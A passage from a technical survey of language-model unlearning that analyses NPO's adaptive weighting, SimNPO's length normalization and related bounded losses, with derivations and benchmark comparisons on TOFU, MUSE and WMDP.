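A loss can also flatten without having a floor. If the weight on an example were $1/(1+|h|)$, the loss would be $-\log(1+|h|)$, which falls without limit. Yet after $t$ steps the log-ratio would have fallen only in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. A loss that keeps falling towards a floor must eventually flatten, but the protection for the model comes from how early this happens.

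### How far one example drifts

Suppose we unlearn a single example with plain gradient descent, and let $c$ be the amount by which one gradient-ascent step lowers its log-ratio. To first order, $c$ is the learning rate times the squared length of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The calculation below treats $c$ as constant, which is reasonable once the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues show why with a linear classifier. When the probability of the label is near zero, the gradient is approximately the input vector, whose length does not change.

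Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a factor of $1/p$, because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$ and $p$ is shrinking. But $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$, so the gradient on the token's logit is only $1-p$. Gradient-ascent steps on a forgotten token therefore stay bounded but never get smaller.

Under gradient ascent, then, $h = -ct$. Under NPO, each step is multiplied by the adaptive weight. Treating the steps as continuous gives

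$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -c\,\frac{2e^{\beta h}}{1+e^{\beta h}}.$$

With $u = -h$, this becomes $(1+e^{\beta u})\,du = 2c\,dt$, and integrating from $u = 0$ yields

$$u + \frac{e^{\beta u}-1}{\beta} = 2ct.$$

Once $\beta u$ is large, the exponential dominates and

$$h \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + 2\beta c t).$$

The table uses the exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$.

| Steps | $h$ under gradient ascent | $h$ under NPO | Adaptive weight |
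|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −7.9 | 0.62 |
| 100 | −100 | −29 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −53 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | −10,000 | −76 | 0.001 |

Eventually, taking ten times as many steps lowers the NPO log-ratio by only another $(\log 10)/\beta$, or 23. Gradient ascent reaches a log-ratio of −100 in 100 steps, while NPO needs about 110,000. NPO's log-ratio still falls without bound, because the weight shrinks roughly as $1/(\beta c t)$ and the sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite.

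### The theorem for a whole forget set

Zhang and colleagues prove the same contrast for a logistic classifier, which gives the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle x, \theta\rangle)$. The forget set has $n$ examples with inputs $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions, and gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ minimizes the forget loss alone. Let $D(t)$ be the combined change in the forget examples' logits after $t$ steps, that is, the square root of $\sum_i \langle x_i, \theta_t - \theta_0\rangle^2$. Then there are positive constants $K_1, \dots, K_5$ such that

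$$K_1\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n} \;\le\; D_{\text{GA}}(t) \;\le\; K_2\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt n},$$

$$K_3\sqrt n\,\log\!\Big(1 + K_4\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big) \;\le\; D_{\text{NPO}}(t) \;\le\; K_3\sqrt n\,\log\!\Big(1 + K_5\frac{\eta t}{n}\Big).$$

The constants do not depend on $t$, $n$ or $d$, but those for NPO depend on $\beta$. The result requires linearly independent inputs, no more forget examples than dimensions, and fixed limits on the lengths of the inputs and the initial weight vector. For NPO, $\eta$ must be at most 1. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, with $|\langle x_i, x_j\rangle| \le C_0/n$ for some constant $C_0$ and every pair of inputs.

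Near-orthogonality reduces the problem to the single example above. A step on example $j$ changes the logit of example $i$ in proportion to $\langle x_i, x_j\rangle$. If these products are small enough, the other examples together change a logit at most half as much as its own example does. Each logit then follows a curve of the form $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + Kt)$, up to constants. The condition is demanding because the overlap between random directions shrinks only as $1/\sqrt d$, which means random inputs would need a dimension of order $n^2$.

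The theorem leaves several questions open for transformers. It involves no retain set, and $D$ measures only the forget examples. How much the prediction for another input changes depends on that input's overlap with the forget examples; an input orthogonal to all of them would keep its prediction even under gradient ascent. In a language model, all answers share most of the weights, the internal features change during training, and twenty questions about one TOFU author are far from orthogonal. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while the TOFU experiments use AdamW, which rescales the steps and so partly offsets the fading. A run of about 125 updates is also short enough for the constants to matter as much as the rate.

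*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives a threshold between convergent and divergent unlearning. The threshold depends on how coherent the data are and on training settings such as the batch size. The paper applies this result to gradient ascent and to training on random labels.

### The test on a small classifier

Zhang and colleagues first tested the argument on the classification problem with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. Each input has 16 numbers. In the main version, the forget and retain inputs form two clouds centred on opposite points, and their labels follow opposite rules. The model passes each input through 128 fixed random features, and training changes only the 128 weights applied to them. The model is small enough to retrain easily, so they could measure the KL divergence between the retrained and unlearned models' predictions on each set. Before unlearning,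 the divergence was 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set.

Every method except training on random forget-set labels brought the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 of the 2,000 steps. Gradient ascent could therefore find a good model, but its retain distance then diverged, even with a retain loss. With the same addition, the retain distances of NPO and of DPO with coin flips as the preferred labels rose slowly and levelled off. This fits an explanation based on the sigmoid weight that the NPO and DPO losses share.

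The problem has more forget examples than trainable weights, which breaks the theorem's conditions, so NPO's advantage isn't confined to the case covered by the proof. After a search for learning rates that kept training stable, NPO's rate was ten times that of gradient ascent, so small steps don't explain its stability. In a second version of the problem, where both sets of inputs came from the same distribution, NPO's rate was 500 times that of gradient ascent, and NPO with a retain loss again ended closest to the retrained model.

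### The test on TOFU

The language-model experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and averaged results over five runs. On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then fell steeply. Some other baselines also passed this small task. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO passed. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss kept forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving model utility.

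The comparison uses each method's results from the pass where its forget quality peaked. This favors gradient ascent, since a developer without a retrained model would not know when to stop. NPO's forget quality leveled off after several passes, so the stopping time mattered much less. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set. It exploded under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO, as expected if the drift were logarithmic.

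They then enlarged the forget set. With equal coefficients on the two terms, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%, but at 50% its forget quality fell to about $10^{-3}$. It passed at 50% with a retain coefficient of 5 and at 90% with a coefficient of 12, with utility above 0.55 both times. These results are somewhat weaker than they look because the experimenters always computed forget quality on the standard 10% subset, so at 90% most of the forgotten authors were untested.

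A retain loss should raise model utility, but Zhang and colleagues were surprised that it also raised forget quality. On the 10% task, forget quality improved as they increased the retain coefficient from 0 to 2, then declined between 2 and 5, while utility rose throughout. They conjecture that forget quality improves because forget-set and retain-set answers share words. NPO lowers the probability of a whole answer, including phrases such as "primary literary genre is", which would still have high probability under a retrained model. The retain loss raises the probability of these phrases again because they also appear in answers about the other authors, so most of the remaining decline falls on the specific facts. The result resembles a retrained model, which can produce the phrasing of such an answer but not reliably the correct genre. If the coefficient is too large, the NPO term probably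 becomes too weak to remove the facts.

Their printed samples fit this account, with fluent sentences that name the wrong facts, although other researchers have found nonsense among NPO's outputs.

### The early steps

The adaptive weight can protect the model only after the weight has fallen. With $\beta = 0.1$, it halves when the log-ratio reaches −11, by which time gradient ascent would have reached −15.5. NPO therefore does any damage that gradient ascent does before the log-ratio reaches −11, only slightly later. Wang and colleagues found that the average weight dropped quickly from 1 to 0 during unlearning, so much of the unlearning takes place while NPO still resembles gradient ascent. SimNPO is meant to remedy this with a weight that, from the first step, depends on the length of each answer.

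### Two measurements of retention

Two later papers measured how much NPO preserves, using extraction strength on the 10% task with Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues added a KL term that keeps the model close to the reference model on retain data. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added an ordinary retain loss. Both papers used five epochs, a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which gives the same number of updates as the original experiment.

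| | With KL term | With retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.5 | between 0.05 and 0.2 |
| Extraction strength, retain data | 0.83 → 0.13 | 0.85 → 0.64 |
| Extraction strength, forget data | 0.83 → 0.14 | 0.86 → 0.10 |
| Model utility | 0.63 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.61 |
| Forget quality afterwards | about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.016 |

In the run with the KL term, extraction strength fell by the same amount on the forget and retain sets. NPO therefore did not unlearn selectively, because the model forgot the intended tenth of the authors but also lost its exact memory of the rest. Extraction strength is a strict measure, though, and with a utility of 0.51 the model could still answer many questions. It had not collapsed as it does under gradient ascent, which reduced utility to zero in the same setup. Neither group reproduced a forget quality above 0.05.

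The difference in $\beta$ cannot explain the gap, because a larger $\beta$ makes the weight fade sooner and should have done less damage. The choice of retention term is not an obvious explanation either. Wang and colleagues found in their gradient analysis that KL protected retain data better than an ordinary retain loss. When Cha and colleagues ran NPO with a retain loss on Phi-1.5, a smaller model, the damage was just as unselective: the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.92 to 0.20 on retain data and from 0.93 to 0.21 on forget data.

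The test questions may differ between the two setups. Wang and colleagues kept 400 retain questions out of unlearning and tested on those. Yang and colleagues describe no such split, and if their retain loss trained on the test questions, it would have reinforced the answers they measured. This is unlikely to explain everything, because good retention was possible in both setups. Weighted gradient ascent, a relative of NPO, kept an extraction strength on retain data of 0.66 in the first and 0.65 in the second.

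A more plausible cause is how each group chose its settings. Wang and colleagues tuned their methods by mixing the unlearned weights with the original ones until the drop in retention was no more than 5%, then comparing how much each model had forgotten. The retention losses they report are far greater than 5%, so these figures seem to come from unmixed models. A setting that works well after mixing can be much too aggressive without it. Yang and colleagues instead searched close to the value of $\beta$ that the NPO paper recommends. If this explanation is right, NPO still needs careful tuning to preserve retention, even though its gradient fades.

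### What the fading gradient costs

A retain loss can stop the drift towards infinity. Suppose gradient ascent lowers a forget-set answer's log-ratio by $c$ per step, and the retain loss raises it by $0.1c$ because the two sets share words and facts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the NPO update balances the retain loss when its weight falls to 0.1, at a log-ratio of −29, and further training no longer changes the log-ratio. Gradient ascent would keep lowering it despite the same retain loss.

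In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this balance leaves too much of the targeted knowledge in the model. They measured the margin between the log-probability of the true token and that of the most likely alternative, at the position in the answer where the model is least certain. They compared 14 unlearning methods on TOFU's 10% task, using three sizes of Llama 3. In 41 of the 42 cases, the margin remained above the retrained model's, which means that the true token was still too likely relative to the alternative. The exception was gradient difference on the 8B model, which had lost its general abilities.

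In one analysis, the NPO gradient on a token shrinks roughly as $p^\beta$ while the retain loss keeps pushing the other way. Longer training does not help, because it leads to the same balance point. The argument assumes that the retain loss keeps the odds of the true token above a certain level, which direct measurements confirmed in 34 of the 42 cases. The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, since gradient difference and some other methods whose gradients do not vanish also stopped above the retrained model in nearly every case. Overlap between the forget and retain sets probably matters too, since about 44% of the two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set.

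Yin and colleagues add a term whose gradient depends on the distance from the retrained model's margin, so the gradient stays strong when the token is already improbable. This brought the margin below the retrained model's in 66 of 70 cases. On the smallest model it ended about 31 nats below, a large overshoot. Utility generally suffered, because a fading gradient leaves some knowledge in place but also protects the rest of the model.

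### Other bounded losses

The inverted hinge loss of Cha and colleagues applies the same principle to individual tokens and needs no reference model. If $p$ is the probability of the token to forget and $p^\ast$ that of the most likely alternative, the loss for that token is

$$\ell = 1 + p - p^\ast,$$

which lies between 0 and 2. Its gradient with respect to the logit of the unwanted token is $p(1 - p + p^\ast)$. For the leading alternative it is $-p^\ast(1 + p - p^\ast)$, and for any other token $v$ it is $p_v(p^\ast - p)$.

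Suppose that "Historical" has a probability of 0.9 and "Romance", the runner-up, has 0.06. The gradient on the logit of "Historical" is 0.14, close to the 0.10 of gradient ascent, and most of the compensating increase goes to "Romance". Once "Historical" has dropped to 0.01 and "Romance" has risen to 0.9, the hinge gradient on "Historical" is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for gradient ascent. The loss again cannot reach its minimum of zero, because the alternative would need a probability of exactly 1, but as with NPO, the gradient fades well before that. Unlike NPO, the loss specifies what the model should write instead, though only as the most probable other token.

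Cha and colleagues tested it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. The table gives their results for Phi-1.5 on the 10% task, with the smallest adapters they tried and a retain loss in every unlearning method.

| Model | Probability of forget answers | Probability of retain answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
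| Retrained | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Inverted hinge | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Inverted hinge, Fisher initialization | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

With the hinge loss alone, the model stayed intact but forgot little. Fisher initialization, which starts the adapters from the parts of the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, made forgetting much faster. The same initialization combined with gradient difference reduced utility to zero. Comparing these two runs is a fairly clean test of the loss, since the adapters, their starting point and the retain loss were the same. NPO's poor result is less conclusive, because all methods used one learning rate that nobody tuned for NPO. NPO was also hardly better than gradient difference here, although with adapters of twice the rank its utility was 0.36,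 against 0.22 for gradient difference.

The hinge loss does less well on forget quality. With Fisher initialization it reached only about $10^{-12}$, compared with $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for NPO. Its average truth ratio on the forget set, which uses paraphrases of the true answers, was 0.49, almost the same as the 0.48 before unlearning and well below the retrained model's 0.63. Training had made the original wording improbable, but the model still favoured the true answer over false ones about as strongly as before.

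Some methods limit other quantities. *BLADE* (2026) uses the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Its loss per token lies between 0 and $\tau \log V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ is a setting below 1. The clamp on entropy is below the maximum, so a model can reach it with finite logits, whereas NPO has no such stopping point. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) keeps a cross-entropy forgetting objective but passes the adapter weights through bounded functions, which restricts how much the model can change even when the loss would otherwise change it further.

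## Does the loss need a reference model?

NPO slows down on an answer once its probability has fallen far enough below the reference model's. Fan and colleagues object that this criterion ignores how probable the answer still is. NPO pushes every answer a similar distance from its starting point, even though some answers start much closer to being forgotten than others. Fan and colleagues call this problem *reference model bias*. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length.

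### Evidence for the bias

Fan and colleagues split the forget set of TOFU's 5% task by answer length. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half, and both values pass the test comfortably. Forget quality is a p-value, and with 100 questions in each half, these values correspond to widest gaps of 0.11 and 0.09 between the truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and retrained models. The gaps differ by two questions in a hundred, which is weak evidence that NPO neglects short answers.

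A test of memorization gave a much larger effect. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the retain set and half of the forget set, then unlearned the whole forget set, including the half not used in fine-tuning.

| | Before unlearning | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, memorized half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

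NPO failed on the half that needed unlearning and did more damage to the rest of the model. The split is extreme, because nobody would normally ask a developer to delete data the model never saw. But models memorize some of their pretraining text far better than the rest, so a milder form of the problem could well occur in practice.

### How the bias arises

Fan and colleagues explain the result by the adaptive weight, which in terms of the two probabilities is

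$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}.$$

At the first step, NPO gives every example a weight of 1, however well the model has memorized it, because the model being trained and the reference model are identical. The argument that NPO gives a strongly memorized answer less weight because its high $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ makes the denominator larger is therefore wrong at this step. Afterwards the weight depends only on the log-ratio, so a memorized answer can have a smaller weight than an unseen one only if its log-probability has already fallen further.

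The opposite probably happens in the early steps. Under gradient ascent, the gradient on the logit of a token with probability $p$ is $1-p$, which is 0.05 when $p=0.95$ and 0.7 when $p=0.3$. The probabilities of memorized answers therefore tend to start falling later, and until they do, those answers keep a larger weight than unseen ones.

The bias can arise even when the weights are equal. Suppose a memorized answer and an unseen answer each have forty tokens, with average token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.3. When both log-ratios have reached −20, both answers have a weight of 0.24 at $\beta = 0.1$, so NPO slows down equally on both. The average token probability has dropped to 0.18 for the unseen answer but is still 0.58 for the memorized one, much of which the model can still recite. Training for longer would lower the memorized answer's probability further, but it would also keep changing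 the model to suppress the unseen answer, which needed no suppression because the model had never learned it.

For length, Fan and colleagues offer a separate argument. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer produces a larger gradient. Under the simplifying assumption that the average token's log-probability has a gradient of the same size in every answer, they estimate that NPO needs about

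$$\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{|y|\,\eta}$$

steps to bring the average token probability down to $\epsilon$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\eta$ the learning rate. Long answers would then always go faster.

This estimate holds only while $\beta|y|$ is small, and $\beta|y|$ is already 4 for a forty-token answer at $\beta = 0.1$. Long answers get a larger push, but they also lose their weight after a smaller change per token, so NPO doesn't always favour them. With the full formula for the weight, a forty-token answer takes about a third fewer steps than a ten-token answer to halve its average token probability, but an eighty-token answer takes more than twice as many steps as the ten-token one.

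### Deleting the reference term

The simplest remedy would be to delete $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the gradient. Setting it to zero leaves $W = 2\pi_\theta^\beta/\pi_\theta^\beta = 2$, whatever the model's probability for the answer. (The SimNPO paper gives this constant as 1.) Without the reference term, the weight can't shrink as the answer's probability falls, so the method becomes gradient ascent.

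Replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with 1 instead of 0 gives a weight of $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(1+\pi_\theta^\beta)$, which still falls as $\pi_\theta$ falls. But $\pi_\theta$ is a product of token probabilities, so it depends heavily on the answer's length. If every token has a probability of 0.9 and $\beta = 0.1$, an answer of five tokens gets a weight of 0.97 and one of two hundred tokens gets 0.22, although the model has learned both equally well.

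### The SimNPO loss

SimNPO removes this dependence by averaging over tokens. It derives from simple preference optimization (SimPO), a variant of DPO for training chat models whose loss for a pair of answers is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

The margin $\gamma \ge 0$ is the amount by which the preferred answer should win. Fan and colleagues drop the term with $y_w$, just as Zhang and colleagues did with DPO, and multiply by $2/\beta$:

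$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big].$$

To find the gradient, let $\bar p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The loss for one example is then $(2/\beta)\log(1 + e^\gamma \bar p^{\,\beta})$, which again has a lower bound of zero. Its derivative with respect to $\log \bar p$ is $2e^\gamma \bar p^{\,\beta}/(1 + e^\gamma \bar p^{\,\beta})$. Since $\log \bar p = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/|y|$, the chain rule adds a factor of $1/|y|$:

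$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W'\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2e^\gamma \bar p^{\,\beta}}{1 + e^\gamma \bar p^{\,\beta}}.$$

The factor $1/|y|$ turns the sum over tokens into an average, so a long answer no longer outweighs a short one in the batch. Because $\bar p$ also averages over tokens, the weight fades at the same per-token probability for answers of any length.

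The margin $\gamma$ determines when the weight starts to fade. The second fraction equals 1 at $\bar p = e^{-\gamma/\beta}$. With $\gamma = 0$, this happens at $\bar p = 1$, so the weight shrinks as soon as the answer becomes less than certain. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 2.5$, it happens at $\bar p = 0.45$, so the weight stays large for longer. When Fan and colleagues varied both settings on TOFU, utility fell as $\gamma$ rose, and $\gamma = 0$, which they use as the default, gave the best balance at every $\beta$.

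If $\beta = 2.5$, $\gamma = 0$ and the average token probability is 0.9, then $\bar p^{\,\beta}$ is 0.768 and the second fraction is 0.87. The weight is therefore 0.17 for a five-token answer and 0.017 for a fifty-token answer. The table shows how these weights change as both answers become less probable, alongside the weights NPO would give them with $\beta = 0.1$ if their average token probability had started at 0.9.

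| Average token probability | SimNPO, 5 tokens | SimNPO, 50 tokens | NPO, 5 tokens | NPO, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.0060 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.00013 | 0.50 | 0.00003 |

SimNPO keeps the ratio between the two answers' weights at ten to one throughout. NPO weights them equally at first, then nearly stops lowering the long answer's probability while it continues to lower the short one's.

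SimNPO also gives more weight to memorized answers than to unseen ones from the start. For two answers of equal length with average token probabilities of 0.95 and 0.3, SimNPO at $\beta = 2.5$ gives the first about ten times the weight of the second, while NPO starts by weighting them equally.

### What replaces the reference model

With $\gamma = 0$, the SimNPO loss is the NPO loss with $\beta/|y|$ in place of $\beta$ and the reference model's probability for every answer replaced by 1, all divided by $|y|$. The loss therefore still needs a baseline for measuring how far an answer's probability has fallen, but that baseline can be a fixed value.

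On the standard TOFU task, this fixed level is almost the same as the reference model's log-probability. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B gives the forget-set answers a probability of about 0.99 per token, so a forty-token answer has $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} \approx -0.4$. At a log-ratio of −20, replacing that value with 0 changes the NPO weight from 0.24 to 0.23. Any advantage of SimNPO on this task must therefore come almost entirely from the length normalization and the choice of settings.

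An ablation by Fan and colleagues supports this. As $\beta$ goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by the answer's length, and the weight no longer decreases. Even so, on the 5% task this version reached a much better forget quality than ordinary gradient difference.

### A test on Markov chains

To control length and memorization separately, Fan and colleagues built a small synthetic problem in which each "text" is a sequence of states numbered 1 to 10. Retain sequences move mostly among states 1 to 3, one group of forget sequences among states 4 to 6, and another among states 7 to 9. A sequence jumps elsewhere with probability 0.2. They trained a four-layer GPT-2 model on 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 from each forget group, keeping a fifth of each for testing, then ran unlearning for 50 steps. Because the true transition probabilities are known,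 they could measure the model's distance from them exactly.

In one version, sequences in the group on states 4 to 6 had length 20 and those in the group on states 7 to 9 had length 5. To forget the short sequences as thoroughly as the retrained model, NPO had to move further from the correct predictions on retain data than SimNPO did. In the other version, all sequences had length 20, but the model had never seen the group on states 7 to 9. For the same damage to retain data, NPO left a wider gap between the two groups than SimNPO did, forgetting the unseen group too much or the seen group too little.

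This second version does test the reference model itself, because the probabilities are far from 1. A model that has learned a group's pattern gives each of its three home states a probability of about 0.27, while a model that hasn't learned it gives each about 0.1. At the experiment's setting of $\beta = 4$, SimNPO's weight is about 50 times smaller at the lower probability, so it almost ignores the unseen sequences. The test's weakness is its scale, since ten tokens and two clean levels of memorization are far from natural text.

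### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

On TOFU's 5% task, averaged over five runs with Llama-2-7B, Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO, with utilities of 0.58 and 0.57. The gap in forget quality is again smaller than it looks, because the largest distances between the distributions are roughly 0.045 and 0.065, a difference of about four of the 200 questions. The 10% task separates the methods more clearly, with forget qualities of 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.29 for NPO. SimNPO also kept the original model's utility there, at 0.62, while NPO's fell to 0.55.

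SimNPO's printed answers are also better than NPO's, though not always. NPO's answers sometimes repeated themselves or contained stray German words such as "Hinweis". When asked about one novelist's writing style, both models produced little except the word "running".

On MUSE, the two methods nearly eliminated verbatim recall of the news articles, but differed on the other scores.

| MUSE News | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO |
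|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memory, forget data | 58.3 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Knowledge memory, forget data | 62.9 | 33.3 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| Privacy leakage (ideal 0) | −98.7 | 0 | 108.9 | 72.9 |
| Knowledge memory, retain data | 54.3 | 53.8 | 37.6 | 39.7 |

SimNPO comes closer than NPO to the retrained model on knowledge and privacy, but its leakage of 73 is still a failure, because an attacker can pick out the forget-set articles by their abnormally high loss. On the Harry Potter books, the retain score fell from 67.0 to 48.3 with SimNPO and to 23.7 with NPO. SimNPO also reduced the score for knowledge of the books to zero, while a retrained model scores 28.9. The MUSE comparison is not quite fair to NPO, because Fan and colleagues tuned SimNPO's settings but took NPO's from the benchmark.

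On the biology questions of WMDP, where Fan and colleagues tuned both methods, SimNPO and NPO each reduced accuracy from 65% to 26%. MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 48% with SimNPO and to 44% with NPO. RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations in three layers, kept MMLU accuracy at 57% but reduced biology accuracy only to 32%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SimNPO, like NPO, still works by driving the model away from its starting point and that some loss of utility is unavoidable.

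### Less forgetting, more retention

Yang and colleagues got different results in their study of reweighting. These are their extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. The original model scores about 0.85 on both sets, and every method has a retain loss.

| Task | NPO, forget data | SimNPO, forget data | NPO, retain data | SimNPO, retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
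| 5% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

On the two smaller tasks, SimNPO forgot less and retained more than NPO. On the 10% task, NPO forgot more and retained more. SimNPO's forget quality was below 0.05 on all three tasks, and on the 5% task it was about 0.0001, where Fan and colleagues had reported 0.99.

The retain coefficient may explain part of this disagreement. Dividing by length makes the forget term much smaller, so the retain loss needs a smaller coefficient to match. Yang and colleagues quote 0.1375 as the value recommended for SimNPO, but searched only between 0.2 and 0.3. A retain loss that is too strong would produce more retention and less forgetting, which is the pattern on the 1% and 5% tasks.

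Their results also suggest that something other than the missing reference model limited SimNPO. Weighted gradient ascent has no reference model either, but it gives each token its own weight. On the 1% task, it lowered extraction strength to 0.05 on forget data and kept it at 0.76 on retain data.

The results were reversed on WMDP, where SimNPO lowered biology accuracy from 65% to 35% but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 59% to 34%. NPO lowered biology accuracy only to 53% and MMLU accuracy to 56%. Yang and colleagues apparently used no retain loss here, since even RMU dropped to 32% on MMLU. The length of the texts probably matters too. For a passage of 500 tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weight halves when the average token has become only 2% less probable, so NPO soon has little effect. At $\beta = 2.5$ and a low token probability, SimNPO's weight halves only when that probability has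 fallen by about a quarter, whatever the length. Length normalization thus removes the early drop in weight that had protected the model on long passages.

Neither NPO nor SimNPO consistently removed more in a comparison on real scientific knowledge. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested unlearning on claims from computer science papers that were probably in the models' pretraining data. When all the weights of OLMo-3-7B were trained with a retain loss, its accuracy on the targeted questions fell from 94% to 75% with NPO and to 65% with SimNPO. With LoRA adapters on Llama-3-8B, NPO removed more, leaving accuracy at 70%, compared with 82% for SimNPO.

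The test is weak evidence of how well SimNPO can perform. Paul and colleagues set $\beta = 0.3$ for both methods, far below the range of 1.5 to 5.5 that Fan and colleagues searched on TOFU, and trained SimNPO at twice NPO's learning rate. Many of the answers are also a single letter or word, so length normalization has little effect. The retain loss made a much bigger difference than the choice of method. With adapters on OLMo, MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 39% under NPO and to 44% under SimNPO, but adding a retain loss kept it at 58% under both.

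### A comparison with equal numbers of trials

Dorna and colleagues come closest to comparing the methods on equal terms. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU's 10% task, with Llama-3.2-1B, and computed three scores for the chosen models. The forgetting score combines extraction strength with three other measures of remaining knowledge, and is higher when less knowledge remains. The privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one under four attacks for detecting training data. The utility score combines model utility with the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three.

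The table includes three methods related to NPO that supply a preferred answer. IDK fine-tuning is supervised training on the reply "I don't know", IDK-DPO uses the same reply as the preferred answer in DPO, and AltPO, from Mekala and colleagues, uses invented answers.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
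| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IDK-DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first of the eight methods when the overall score includes privacy, but falls behind NPO when it doesn't. Without privacy, gradient difference ranks first and the retrained model would score only 0.47, because a model then scores higher for knowing less than one that never saw the data. The two rankings correspond to the two goals of unlearning, which are matching the retrained model and removing hazardous knowledge. SimNPO is ideal for the first because its forgetting score almost equals the retrained model's, while NPO is better for the second because it removes more.

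The way Dorna and colleagues chose the settings may have exaggerated NPO's privacy problem. A developer has no retrained model for comparison, so the researchers selected each method's best trial by forgetting and utility alone. That favours settings that forget as much as possible without lowering utility, and it could lead NPO to forget much more than the retrained model. A milder NPO setting might have scored better on privacy, but this rule would have excluded it.

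## Which tokens and examples should be penalized most?

NPO and SimNPO both follow the gradient-ascent gradient and differ in the weight they put on each answer. In their study of reweighting, Yang and colleagues describe a general class of such methods, in which each token can have its own weight $w_k$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget set}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} w_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\Big],$$

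where $y_{<k}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $k$. Gradient ascent sets every $w_k$ to 1. NPO and SimNPO use one weight for all the tokens in an answer. Later methods vary the weight within the answer, which raises the question of which words to push down hardest.

### From a weight to a loss

Suppose that the weight on a token is a function $w(u)$ of its log-probability $u$ and nothing else. The derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is then $w(u)$, so up to a constant the loss is the integral of the weight:

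$$\ell(u) = -\int_u^0 w(s)\,ds.$$

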